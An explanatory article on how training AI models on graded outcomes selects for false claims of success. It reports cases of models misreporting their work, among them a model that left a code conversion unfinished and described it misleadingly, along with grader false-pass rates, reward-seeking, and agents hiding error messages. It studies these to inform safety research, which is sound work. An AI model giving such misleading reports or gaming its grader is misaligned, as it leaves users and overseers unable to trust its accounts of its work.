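# How rewarding outcomes trains AI models into errors that look like success, and whether the bias is the model's own motive

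## What the question is

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, partly by having them attempt tasks and reinforcing what they did in the attempts that scored well. The score comes from a test or a judge, and both sometimes pass work that failed. Training can therefore favor mistakes and misreports that make the work look more successful than it was. Researchers disagree about whether the model makes such errors because it is trying to look successful or because training simply kept whatever passed.

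Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher in AI safety, describes an example in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay about his work with two of Anthropic's models. He asked one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, to convert a program to an asynchronous design, which lets a program work on one job while another is waiting. He also wanted to be able to interrupt the program at various points. The model wrote a plan that included testing the changes. It then wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. It did not add any of the interruptions or test its changes. The existing tests still passed because they ran the same code as before. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions "for backward compatibility". When Greenblatt asked how things worked, the model did not mention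 that the conversion was unfinished. When he asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not.

The line about the additive approach is true, since the old versions did remain, but a reader would still think that the program now ran on the new design. Greenblatt attributes the episode to a mix of limited ability and something worse, and he was giving the model harder and vaguer work than most users do. But models newer than Opus 4.5 still give misleading reports. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (September 2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues asked twelve of them to review sets of files. Of the runs that left at least one file unread, 80.4% ended in a report that either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap.

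### How training on outcomes works

A language model gives each possible next piece of text a probability, given the text so far. Researchers call this rule for assigning probabilities a *policy*. Outcome-graded reinforcement learning changes the policy by having the model attempt one task after another. An attempt might be a few lines of algebra or hours of work on a large program followed by a report. A *grader* scores the result of the whole attempt, and the training process then adjusts the model's internal parameters to make the outputs in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less probable.

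One widely used version has simple arithmetic, which Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, set out in a survey of 58 studies of grader errors. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 if the grader accepts it and 0 if not. The push that attempt $i$ receives is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s + \epsilon}$$

where $m$ is the average reward over all the attempts, $s$ is the standard deviation of those rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and the grader accepts two. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted attempt gets a push of about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. If one of the two accepted attempts is a conversion that converts nothing, it gets +1.7 as well. In the basic form of the method the push also covers the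 attempt from end to end: sensible decisions, wasted ones and the closing report all become more likely together.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) makes the same point in general form. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the usual name for reinforcement learning that relies on automatic checks.) Training raises the probability that the grader accepts the model's work, and that probability doesn't distinguish correct work from errors the grader let through.

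### What a grader can check

Some graders are *verifiers*, programs that check a result, for example by running tests or comparing it with an answer key. Others are *judges*, people or models that score a result by looking at it. Developers use both. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rules and test cases for math and programming problems with checkable answers, and a trained scoring model for tasks like creative writing. DeepSeek preferred rules wherever it could use them because it considered them "resistant to manipulation or exploitation".

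That confidence was somewhat misplaced. A test suite checks only whether code gives the right outputs on the inputs someone chose to include. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, in which an automated attacker looked for wrong fixes that would pass the tests and found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Programs that check mathematical answers, by contrast, are almost always right when they accept one. Their usual error is to reject correct answers in an unexpected format, which does not reward false success.

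A test suite also doesn't evaluate the report, so a frank report and a misleading one earn the same score. A judge can evaluate the report, along with qualities that no test covers, which is why training on open-ended work depends on judges. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a model decides whether the response meets each criterion on a list, and the verdicts add up to a reward. But when a judge sets the score, presentation can affect it. One model that checked mathematical answers produced 33.6% false positives in the studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, and researchers have got judges to approve a response consisting of a single colon. Yang, He and colleagues warn in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, that an evaluator which credits stated success may end up rewarding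 the report instead of the work. They also note that some judges inspect files and logs, so how much a judge misses depends a lot on what evidence it has and how thoroughly it checks that evidence.

Different graders would have scored the work in Greenblatt's case differently. It would have earned full marks on the program's old test suite but failed a new test of whether the program could be interrupted halfway. A judge who saw only the summary might well have passed it, while one who searched the code for calls to the new functions would have found that nothing called them by default. These results are hypothetical, because the episode took place in ordinary use with no grader. The idea that the model brought the habit with it from training is an inference that needs its own evidence.

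### From error to deception

Four different things could be going on in a case like this, and people often run them together.

The model may have made a random error. It lost track of a long task, say, and on another run it might have finished the conversion and reported that it had failed. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, have a way of measuring this. They put the same task to a model many times and split its error into *bias*, a steady pull toward a particular wrong outcome, and *variance*, the scatter from one run to the next:

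$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance rather than bias. This is a reason to be cautious about seeing a purpose behind every failure on a long task. But it doesn't settle much here, because bias in this sense includes any consistent mistake, whether or not it makes the model look good. A model could also fail at the work in a different way each time while its reports always slanted the same way.

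Finding out whether a model's errors lean toward success requires counting misreports in both directions. *CodeActionBench* (2026) does this for models that control a simulated two-armed robot. The model ends each attempt by declaring success or failure, and a hidden program checks the declaration. Claude Opus 5, running in the benchmark's standard software, claimed success on 13 of its 38 failed attempts and claimed failure on none of its 37 successes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's own software, claimed success on 3 of 20 failed attempts and failure on 1 of 55 successes. Both models' errors lean toward false success. But a model that thinks it has failed can keep trying, while one that thinks it has succeeded stops and declares success, so some surplus of false successes would appear even if the model's judgment were unbiased. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) reports a similar ambiguity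 in models that claimed success after making no progress at all. Their behavior is consistent both with misjudging the situation and with using the success report as a default way to exit.

Whether an output misleads depends on its effect on the reader. Smyth and colleagues count a report as an overclaim when the model's own record of its actions contradicts it, and they deliberately leave intent out of the definition. *AI Deception* (2025) applies even the word "deception" to any signal that systematically induces false beliefs to the sender's advantage, whatever causes the signal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, many philosophers hold that deceiving has to be intentional, and use "mislead" for causing a false belief with or without intent. They use "palter" for making a true statement in order to imply a falsehood. The same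 line about the additive approach would be paltering if the model meant Greenblatt to draw the wrong conclusion, and otherwise just an unhelpful truth.

An output can mislead people, and a system can be biased toward producing it, without the output being meant to mislead. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates this with a machine that flips two fair coins. One coin decides whether the machine announces that it will trade on inside information, and the other decides whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the output reads like a plan to cheat and conceal it. Weighting the coins toward that result makes it more frequent, but the machine still has no aim of influencing what anyone believes.

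Shkolnikov suggests looking for evidence of an aim by checking whether a model favors falsehoods specifically where they bring an advantage. Denying a trade that happened protects the gains, for example, but confessing to one that never happened does not. This check is useful, but training on outcomes complicates it, because a habit that grew out of reward would also appear mainly where falsehoods had brought an advantage. Shkolnikov's stricter test, which handles this problem better, is whether the model's preference shifts with how much there is to gain from misleading this particular recipient, which depends on what the recipient already knows.

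### Represented intent

The coin machine lacks *represented intent*, an internal state that stands for the goal of making someone believe something false and that guides what the model does. The definition is neutral about consciousness. It requires both the representation and its influence on behavior. A model that can write convincing dialogue for a con man presumably has some internal representation of fooling people, but that representation has no bearing on the model's own reports unless it also guides them.

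A model can represent the truth about its work and fail to use it without trying to hide it. *Claim Laundering* (2026) studied models that had to decide whether an agent's last action had taken effect, given a written record containing the claim that it had. On a simulated shopping site, the models' own scores separated real successes from failures little better than chance, at 0.53 to 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple statistical readout of the same models' internal states reached 1.00. The internal states therefore contained evidence of the failure, but the models' output still followed the record. *Claim Laundering* cautions that being able to read the information out does not reveal how the model uses it, or why its output follows the record.

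A model can also represent its grader's wishes without aiming to deceive. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behavior. In one transcript, which they chose as an illustration, a user asks a version of OpenAI's o3 for an odd number, but accompanying data shows that the grader rewards even ones. The model chooses to satisfy the grader instead of the user, which it can do without aiming to give anyone a false belief. Pleasing a grader becomes deceiving it only when the grader rewards success, the work has failed, and the model tries to hide the failure from the grader.

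The first question is whether scoring outcomes can bias a model toward apparent success without giving it the aim to deceive. If it can, the second question is whether that bias is a motivation the model has or only a fact about its training. Selection can produce a bias in things that have no motives. For example, a shopkeeper who throws out every scale that undercharges will end up with scales that overcharge. A language model is much more complicated than a scale, so whether its bias is a motivation is open to argument.

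One answer is that the bias comes from the training process, which made certain flattering errors more common because graders accepted them, and that the model has no motive. Another is that the model has acquired a motive of its own, to look successful or to score well with whoever is grading, and chooses its actions to that end. The third, which Greenblatt leans toward, is that the model has something like a person's motivated bias, a learned tendency to reach favorable conclusions about its own work, which shapes what it reports without any intention to deceive.

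## How scoring results selects errors that look like success

Scoring outcomes can make a model's failures look more and more like successes, even if nothing in the model aims at that. The ordinary training rule and a grader that sometimes passes failed work are enough to cause this, and a small calculation shows how.

### The training rule

The push $A_i$, which compares an attempt's reward with the average for its group, sets how strongly training reinforces the attempt. The policy-gradient rule turns these pushes into a change in the model. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, write it as

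$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $x$ for the task, $y_i$ for one of the $G$ attempts at it, and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to that attempt. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the direction in which to shift the parameters to make the attempt more probable. Training multiplies each attempt's direction by its push, averages the results, and takes a step of size $\eta$.

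The rule scores each attempt only relative to the others in its group. If a model fails a task eight times and the grader rejects all eight attempts, every push is zero. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) point out in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* that such a task contributes nothing to learning. If one of the eight instead falsely claims success and the grader accepts it, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so that attempt gets a push of +2.6 and each of the others gets −0.4. On tasks the model can't do, it therefore learns only when the grader accepts a false claim.

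### A worked example

To see where this leads over many steps, it helps to shrink the model to a short list of probabilities, one for each kind of output. Rad and colleagues show that if each step also carries a penalty for moving away from the current policy, the step multiplies an option's probability by an exponential of its score and then rescales everything to add up to one. With a step size of 1 and fixed average rewards, $n$ rounds of this give

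$$p_n(i) = \frac{p_0(i)\,e^{\,n\,r(i)}}{\sum_j p_0(j)\,e^{\,n\,r(j)}}$$

where $p_0(i)$ is the option's starting share and $r(i)$ its average reward. (Subtracting the group average from every reward changes nothing here, because the rescaling cancels it.) Biologists use the same mathematics for natural selection: a type spreads when it does better than the population average.

Suppose that at the start of training, 10% of a model's attempts are true successes, 10% are false claims of success, and 80% are honest failure reports. The grader passes 95% of the true successes, 30% of the false claims, and none of the honest failure reports.

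| Rounds | True successes | False claims | Honest failure reports | False claims as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 11% |
| 1 | 21.7% | 11.3% | 67.0% | 14% |
| 3 | 62.3% | 8.9% | 28.8% | 24% |
| 5 | 90.3% | 3.5% | 6.2% | 36% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 0.15% | 0.06% | 71% |

By most measures this training run is successful. True successes come to make up most of the results, and false claims of success rise briefly, then nearly vanish. But when the model does fail, it now usually tells the user it succeeded, whereas at the start it honestly reported eight failures in nine.

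When a task is impossible, perhaps because the model lacks a tool it needs, there are no true successes to displace the false claims. If there is again one false claim for every eight honest reports at the start, false claims make up 71% of all attempts after 10 rounds and about 98% after 20.

### The break-even condition

Dividing the formula for false claims by the one for honest reports gives

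$$\frac{p_n(\text{false})}{p_n(\text{honest})} = \frac{p_0(\text{false})}{p_0(\text{honest})}\; e^{\,n\,(f-c)}$$

where $f$ is the false pass rate and $c$ is the average credit for an honest failure report. True successes have dropped out of the expression. False claims gain on honest reports exactly when $f$ is greater than $c$, however good the grader is at recognizing correct work. A small gap between them only slows things down: with $f = 0.30$ and no credit for honesty, false claims overtake honest reports around round 7, and with $f = 0.03$ they do so around round 70.

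Raising $c$ to 0.4 reverses the trend, and false claims fall from 11% of failures to about 4% in 10 rounds, while true successes still reach 97% of attempts. A perfect verifier that ignores the closing report has $f = 0$ and $c = 0$. It makes failures rarer but doesn't change how the model reports them, so the ratio stays at one to eight.

A credit is harder to set when the model doesn't know whether it has succeeded. Say it puts the chance that its work is right at $q$. With the example's pass rates and a credit of 0.4, claiming success pays better on average when

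$$0.95\,q + 0.30\,(1-q) > 0.4$$

which is true for any $q$ above about 0.15. A model that was 80% sure it had failed would still score better by claiming success. The credit would have to be about 0.63 to move the threshold to even odds, and a credit that large makes it tempting to give up on hard tasks without trying.

Some developers do reward admissions of this kind. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company Reflection trained its model Beam on factual questions. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, declining to answer earned 0.5, and a wrong answer earned 0. If the judge makes no mistakes, answering earns more on average than declining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. If the judge passed 30% of wrong answers, that threshold would drop to 29%. Reflection also had to train the model on examples of declining before reinforcement learning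 began, because it rarely declined on its own. In the formula, a share of zero stays at zero whatever it is multiplied by, so training can't reinforce an honest report that the model never produces.

### What the toy leaves out

The break-even condition is exact for the exponential update but not for every version of the rule. If training adjusts one number per option by the plain policy gradient, without the penalty, that number changes by the option's advantage times its current probability. Training then pushes common failures down harder than rare ones, and Rad and colleagues find that wrong answers with equal scores drift toward being equally common. Under that rule, even the perfect verifier would slowly raise false claims from 11% of failures toward half. The credit of 0.4 wouldn't reverse that rise right away, because true successes pull the average score above the scores of both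 kinds of failure, and training pushes the more common honest reports down harder. Where true success is impossible, the condition holds under both rules.

Real training also works from samples, which adds noise. Rad and colleagues compare this noise to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in small populations. The noise's typical size shrinks only with the square root of the number of attempts. *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics*, a post by the AI safety research group Geodesic, simulates how such chance differences affect training. In one simulation, faithful work earns an average reward of 0.8, because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks, and a hack that always fools the grader earns 1. With small batches, runs from the same starting point spread out widely, some toward faithful work and some toward the hack, depending on what the model happened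 to try early on. Starting with few hacks steers training toward faithful work for a while, but in this toy model enough further training leads to the hack anyway.

Developers often limit how far a model changes during training by adding a penalty for departing from the original model. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the toy example settles where it would have been after $1/\beta$ rounds without the penalty. A penalty of 0.1 would therefore leave it where it was at round 10, with false claims in 71% of failures.

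The toy model understates the effect because it gives every false claim the same chance of passing, when some are more convincing than others. If half of them passed 60% of the time and the other half never passed, the average pass rate would still be 30% at the start, but selection would also favor the convincing half. After 10 rounds, false claims would make up 96% of failures instead of 71%, and nearly all of them would be convincing ones.

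The biggest omission is that a language model uses the same parameters to produce all of its outputs, rather than storing a separate number for each kind, so reinforcing one output changes the probability of others. Predicting these side effects is hard, but there is an exact way to account for them afterward.

### The Price equation and trait hitchhiking

In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the same equation for a model in training. Let $s_t$ be a score for how much of some trait an output has at step $t$, for example 1 if it falsely claims success and 0 if not. The average level of the trait is $T_t = \mathbb{E}_t[s_t]$, where $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over the model's outputs at that step. Let $\omega_t$ be the factor by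 which the update multiplies an output's probability. Averaging over the new model is then the same as averaging over the old one with each output weighted by $\omega_t$, so

$$\Delta T_t = \mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t\, s_{t+1}] - \mathbb{E}_t[s_t]$$

Writing $s_{t+1}$ as $s_t + \Delta s_t$ and using the fact that $\omega_t$ averages to 1 gives

$$\Delta T_t = \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}(\omega_t, s_t)}_{\text{selection}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_t[\omega_t\,\Delta s_t]}_{\text{transmission}}$$

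The selection term measures how much more common a trait becomes when the update raises the probability of outputs that have it. The transmission term measures changes in the trait score of a given output. It is zero for any trait that can be identified from the output alone, because a false claim is false whichever version of the model wrote it. In the first round of the worked example, the update multiplies the probability of a false claim by 1.131. The covariance is therefore $0.1 \times 1.131 - 0.1$, or 1.3 percentage points, which matches the rise from 10% to 11.3% in the table.

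Training can make a trait more common without rewarding it, as long as the trait tends to occur in outputs that training makes more likely. Soubki and colleagues call this *trait hitchhiking* and compare it to a Soviet experiment in which breeders selected foxes only for tameness and within a few generations also got floppy ears and curled tails.

The first test was a simulated policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Every action had a hidden quality that determined its chance of reward, and some actions also had a trait that did not affect the reward. Training spread the trait when it was more common among high-quality actions and made it rarer when it was more common among low-quality ones. The equation necessarily reproduced both curves, because every term can be computed exactly in a policy this small.

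They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers. Some runs had no suggestions. In the others, each question came with a user's suggestion, which was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. To measure deference, the researchers showed the model 512 questions with one wrong suggestion and then with a different wrong one, and checked whether its answers changed to match. A model that ignored suggestions would score 0, and one that always copied them would score 1. The score stayed near zero in the runs without suggestions and in those where suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time. But the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in one of the three runs at 50%, two of the three at 75% and two of the three at 90%. Across conditions, the equation's final estimate was within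 0.016 of the measured change.

Deference isn't quite like the foxes' ears, because copying a user who is usually right does earn reward. The trait therefore caused some of its own success, like a false claim that passes 30% of the time. But it was far from the best strategy. Copying suggestions that are right 75% of the time scores 75%, while the models trained without suggestions learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly.

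In the third test, Soubki and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on arithmetic word problems and measured its internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks that activity into many separate features. They tracked 15 features: the five that correlated most positively with correct answers before training, the five that correlated most negatively, and five with almost no correlation. They trained only the layers after the measured one, which kept the transmission term at zero. Over 20 updates, the positive features generally became more active and the negative ones less active, leveling off after three to five steps, while the neutral ones mostly stayed the same. The changes calculated from the equation for each step correlated with the measured changes at 0.98, with a slope of 1.02.

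These fits are weaker evidence about training than they seem. The equation is an identity, so it always holds, and a close fit mainly shows that a modest number of samples is enough to estimate its terms. Computing $\omega_t$ also requires the updated model, so the equation can explain a change only after it has happened. Soubki and colleagues call it accounting rather than forecasting. They did find that a feature's correlation with reward at the start of training usually predicted the direction in which the feature would move.

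It doesn't always. Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, trained a small model on math problems, where its longer responses to a given problem were slightly less likely to be correct than its shorter ones. Ten steps of training nevertheless raised the average response from 585 tokens (the word fragments that models write in) to 964. The explanation is that a model's outputs respond far more strongly to some parameter changes than to others. If $z_k$ and $r_k$ measure how a behavior and the reward line up with direction $k$ in parameter space, and $\mu_k$ measures how sensitive the outputs are to movement in that direction, then

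$$\mathrm{Cov}(z, r) \approx \sum_k z_k\, r_k \qquad\text{but}\qquad \text{initial change in } z = \sum_k \mu_k\, z_k\, r_k$$

up to a leftover term in the covariance. A single very sensitive direction can therefore outweigh a negative total. So a habit of claiming success could in principle spread even if the grader slightly disfavored it, or shrink even if the grader rewarded it.

Selection arithmetic seems able to approximately forecast real training runs, or at least the direction of change. For Beam, Reflection measured how common a behavior was before reinforcement learning and how much better it scored than the alternatives, then put both numbers into an equation much like the toy's, with a single constant fitted on one run. The version for rewards predicted how much each part of the reward would rise across 318 runs, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains.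 A simpler predictor, the best result the starting model could reach in several tries, had a correlation of 0.46. The version for behaviors correctly predicted whether training would amplify or suppress a misbehavior under different reward functions.

### Why unchecked steps get credit

A trait can also hitchhike within a single attempt, because the training rule pushes on every token in it. The probability of an attempt is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the gradient splits into one term per token. Mishra and colleagues prove that when the only reward comes at the end, the same $A_i$ multiplies every term. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the question of which design choice was essential when a program passes all its tests, but the final score doesn't show this.

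*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) puts this in a formula. Imagine that each token $t$ makes its own contribution $a_t$ to the result. The push on that token is then

$$A_i = a_t + \sum_{\tau \neq t} a_\tau$$

and in an attempt thousands of tokens long, the sum of everyone else's contributions swamps the token's own. A sentence that falsely says the tests were run gets pushed up because the code above it happened to work.

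Averaged over enough attempts, however, much of this cancels. If what the model writes at some point has no effect on the score, then every alternative it might have written there gets the same average push, and equal pushes on all the alternatives add up to no change:

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi(a) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Whole-attempt scoring doesn't by itself favor false reports over true ones. But a model may get only eight attempts at a task, far too few for the noise to cancel. A habit that is reinforced early by chance will then appear in more of the later samples.

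Some unchecked steps do affect the score. For example, leaving Greenblatt's program on its old functions would have earned credit from the old tests. Similarly, a judge who marks down hesitant reports of good work favors confident wording. The model uses the same parameters to write reports on failed work, so the confidence may well spread to those too.

*Intern-Med* (2026), a paper on training models for medical reasoning, describes a method that checks each response against a list of intermediate conclusions and concentrates credit on the steps that reach a new one. When no sampled response gets the right answer, the method gives every step equal credit, so it can't single out useful steps on tasks the model always fails.

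### Deceptive inflation

How far can this go if training runs to its end? Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study the case where people judge a model's work from a partial view of it, such as a log file. Let $G$ be the true value of an attempt and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the value that the evaluator expects it to have after seeing the log. The evaluator's errors are

$$E^+ = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G) \qquad\text{and}\qquad E^- = \max(0,\; G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

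where $E^+$ is overestimation and $E^-$ is underestimation. Write $J$ for a policy's average true value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ for its average apparent value. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to some reference policy if both its average overestimation and its apparent value are higher. The opposite fault, *overjustification*, is to reduce underestimation at the cost of true value, like a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

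Neither definition mentions what the model believes or wants. Lang and colleagues use the word "deception" without requiring intention, as *AI Deception* does, and they contrast their approach with research that requires it.

Their main theorem compares a policy that maximizes apparent value, $J_{\text{obs}}$, but not true value, $J$, with one that maximizes $J$ but not $J_{\text{obs}}$. Relative to the second policy, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. This follows because, for any policy, $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. The first policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so this difference is larger for it, and it must have higher overestimation, lower underestimation, or both. Higher overestimation combined with higher apparent value is deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation combined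 with lower true value is overjustification.

In one example an agent has to install graphics software, and it can add a command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention the software, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the errors. An evaluator who isn't suspicious enough will rate that log above one that shows an error message, and training will produce an agent that hides errors. Simulated agents stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of evaluator suspicion that the theory predicted.

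The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log, that the evaluator compares attempts using a fixed formula based on their expected value, and that training has unlimited comparisons and finds the policy with the highest apparent value. Real training meets none of these assumptions exactly. The theorem also assumes that the evaluator doesn't know the policy. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how often the agent hid its errors would correct for that, and apparent and true value would be equal on average.

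The worked example fits these definitions if the pass rate is taken as the evaluator's estimate, with true success worth 1 and failure worth 0. On the impossible tasks, average overestimation rises from 0.03 to 0.29 over 20 rounds and apparent value rises with it, which is deceptive inflation relative to the starting policy. On the tasks the model can learn, the same training process doesn't produce deceptive inflation, because failures become so rare that overestimation falls almost to zero. The theorem applies to the impossible tasks only if an honest failure report is worth more than a false claim. If both are worth 0, always making false claims has as much true value as any other policy.

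The toy model consists of three probabilities, so nothing in it could have an intention. A language model is far more complex, but the training rule still responds only to outputs and scores. Geodesic simulates this with two patterns of thought, one aligned and one misaligned, that act identically on the training tasks and differently elsewhere. Runs that start with different mixtures of the two have indistinguishable training curves, and whichever pattern was more common at the start comes to dominate. A related post, *Physics of RL*, notes that in the extreme case a model could earn high reward from a memorized table of good actions without representing reward at all. However, the post's own toy model predicts that more varied training makes reasoning about reward more likely to prevail.

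## What training experiments and field measurements show

The selection argument depends on graders passing some failed work. Researchers measured in 2026 how often real graders do this, and several groups trained models against such graders to see what the models learned.

### Graders that accept failures

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models as judges of computer-use agents, which operate websites and applications as a person would. Three human annotators labeled each of 1,019 runs as a success or failure, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Each judge received the agent's reasoning and actions at every step, along with the last five screenshots. The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 11% of the failed runs. The median judge passed 21%, and the most lenient, Qwen3-VL-30B, passed 54%. Every judge's most common error was accepting an incomplete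 task as complete, and this made up two-thirds of all errors. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one, far more than the slight surplus of failed runs in the sample would explain.

Judges did much worse on a subset of 284 difficult runs, where the records of failed runs read like those of completed tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 marked 30% of those failures as successes, the same rate as in the worked example, and Qwen3-VL-30B marked more than 98% as successes. Pooling the judges' verdicts barely helped, because judges tend to be wrong about the same runs.

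The judges relied mostly on text. Changing which screenshots they saw changed their accuracy by less than half a point, while removing the agent's reasoning and actions lowered it by 7.2 points and reversed 22.7% of verdicts. Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely on the agent's own narrative, so a confident closing claim can fool them. This conclusion goes slightly beyond the test results, because the list of actions is legitimate evidence and removing only the reasoning lowered accuracy by just 1.8 points. Better evidence comes from an experiment on judges of robot performance that Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe in their survey *When the World Is the Test Suite*. The judges watched clips of a robot getting further from completing its task, with a line of log text beside the pictures. They abandoned a correct verdict 10 to 35 percentage points more often when that line was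 a claim of progress than when it was neutral.

A grader's mistakes affect training only if they change the push $A_i$ that attempts receive. In *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (2026), Mao, Wen and colleagues measured this for an agent that practices shopping in a web store simulated by a language model. The model also predicts whether each purchase meets the customer's requirements, and that prediction is the reward. The researchers replayed 9,216 of the agent's attempts in the real shopping program to find the wrong predictions. False successes were 2.9 to 10.9 times as common as false failures, depending on which saved version of the agent made the attempts. Correcting only the false successes removed 72.2% to 89.5% of the error in the pushes.

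False successes also increased during training. After 30 updates the agent produced 37 of them in 1,024 attempts, and after 75 updates it produced 131 on the same tasks, while false failures stayed between 8 and 12. The simulated store did not change, so the increase came from the agent shifting toward purchases that the store wrongly accepted.

Mao and colleagues also continued training from one saved version of the agent under different corrections, each applied to a random half of the task groups. The agent then completed 45.0% of test tasks with no corrections, 52.5% with false failures corrected, and 60.5% with false successes corrected. Correcting both gave only 55.0%, which suggests that differences of several points could be noise.

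The direction of the error varies. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the replayed attempts contained 97 false failures and 45 false successes. A grader like that mostly slows learning by rejecting good work, but by the break-even condition, it could still favor false success over admitted failure.

### Experiments that change the reward

Training the same model twice, once with a lenient grader and once with an accurate one, is the cleanest way to test whether the lenient grader causes convincing errors. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, did this with grade-school math problems. Small Qwen models judged their own answers without seeing the correct ones, and were then trained to prefer answers they had accepted to answers they had rejected. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the models' reasoning. After two rounds, the judge's pass rate for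 the main model had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy had gone from 21% to 20%. In the control runs, which rewarded a match with the correct answer, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed.

The model was judging its own answers, so it might just have become more lenient. To check, Zhou had the original, untrained version judge the wrong answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the later errors, though a Llama model's acceptance rate rose only from 48% to 57%. The wrong answers that passed were neatly laid out but had bad arithmetic, and they were shorter on average than before. As Zhou notes, Wen and colleagues showed in 2025 that training on human feedback can also teach models to mislead human evaluators.

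The effect was much smaller when the models could reason before answering. With reasoning, they got 76–88% of the problems right before training, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy after training was only 9 to 13 points. A model that rarely fails produces few errors that could pass as successes, so the main experiment, where accuracy was low, resembles the impossible tasks in the worked example more than it resembles routine work.

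*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on a robot arm trained to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. One set of training runs used Robometer, a learned reward model that estimates from camera images and the instruction whether the robot succeeded. The other used the simulator's record of whether the middle drawer had opened. All runs started from the same policy and used the same training method.

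| Reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Simulator's record | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

The 1.6-point change is within the margin of error. The difference between the two rewards remained when the researchers added more runs, and it also appeared on a physical robot. Policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of the robot trials, compared with 10.0% for policies trained on the simulator's record and 8.3% for the starting policy.

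Robometer scored successes slightly higher than wrong-drawer failures, averaging 0.64 and 0.61. The average over all the starting policy's attempts was only 0.32, because in most failures the robot accomplished very little. Both outcomes therefore scored above average, and both became more common, as the selection formula predicts. Luo and colleagues used the same reasoning to predict the results of other training runs. In a block-stacking task with three arrangements of the blocks, they predicted that training with Robometer would make wrong-block stacks more common in only one. Those stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two. Their predictions were right in all nine such studies, and they had made seven of the predictions before training.

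To test the cause further, the researchers edited the images of each attempt before Robometer scored it. They put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original place and redrew the images. A robot that had opened the wrong drawer then appeared to have opened nothing, and training no longer made that failure more common.

This is strong evidence that selection alone can produce failures that look like success. The policy turns camera images into arm movements and writes no reports, and there is little reason to think it represents what anyone believes. But a language model can represent people's beliefs, and the result doesn't rule out that such a model acquires an aim to deceive under the same pressure.

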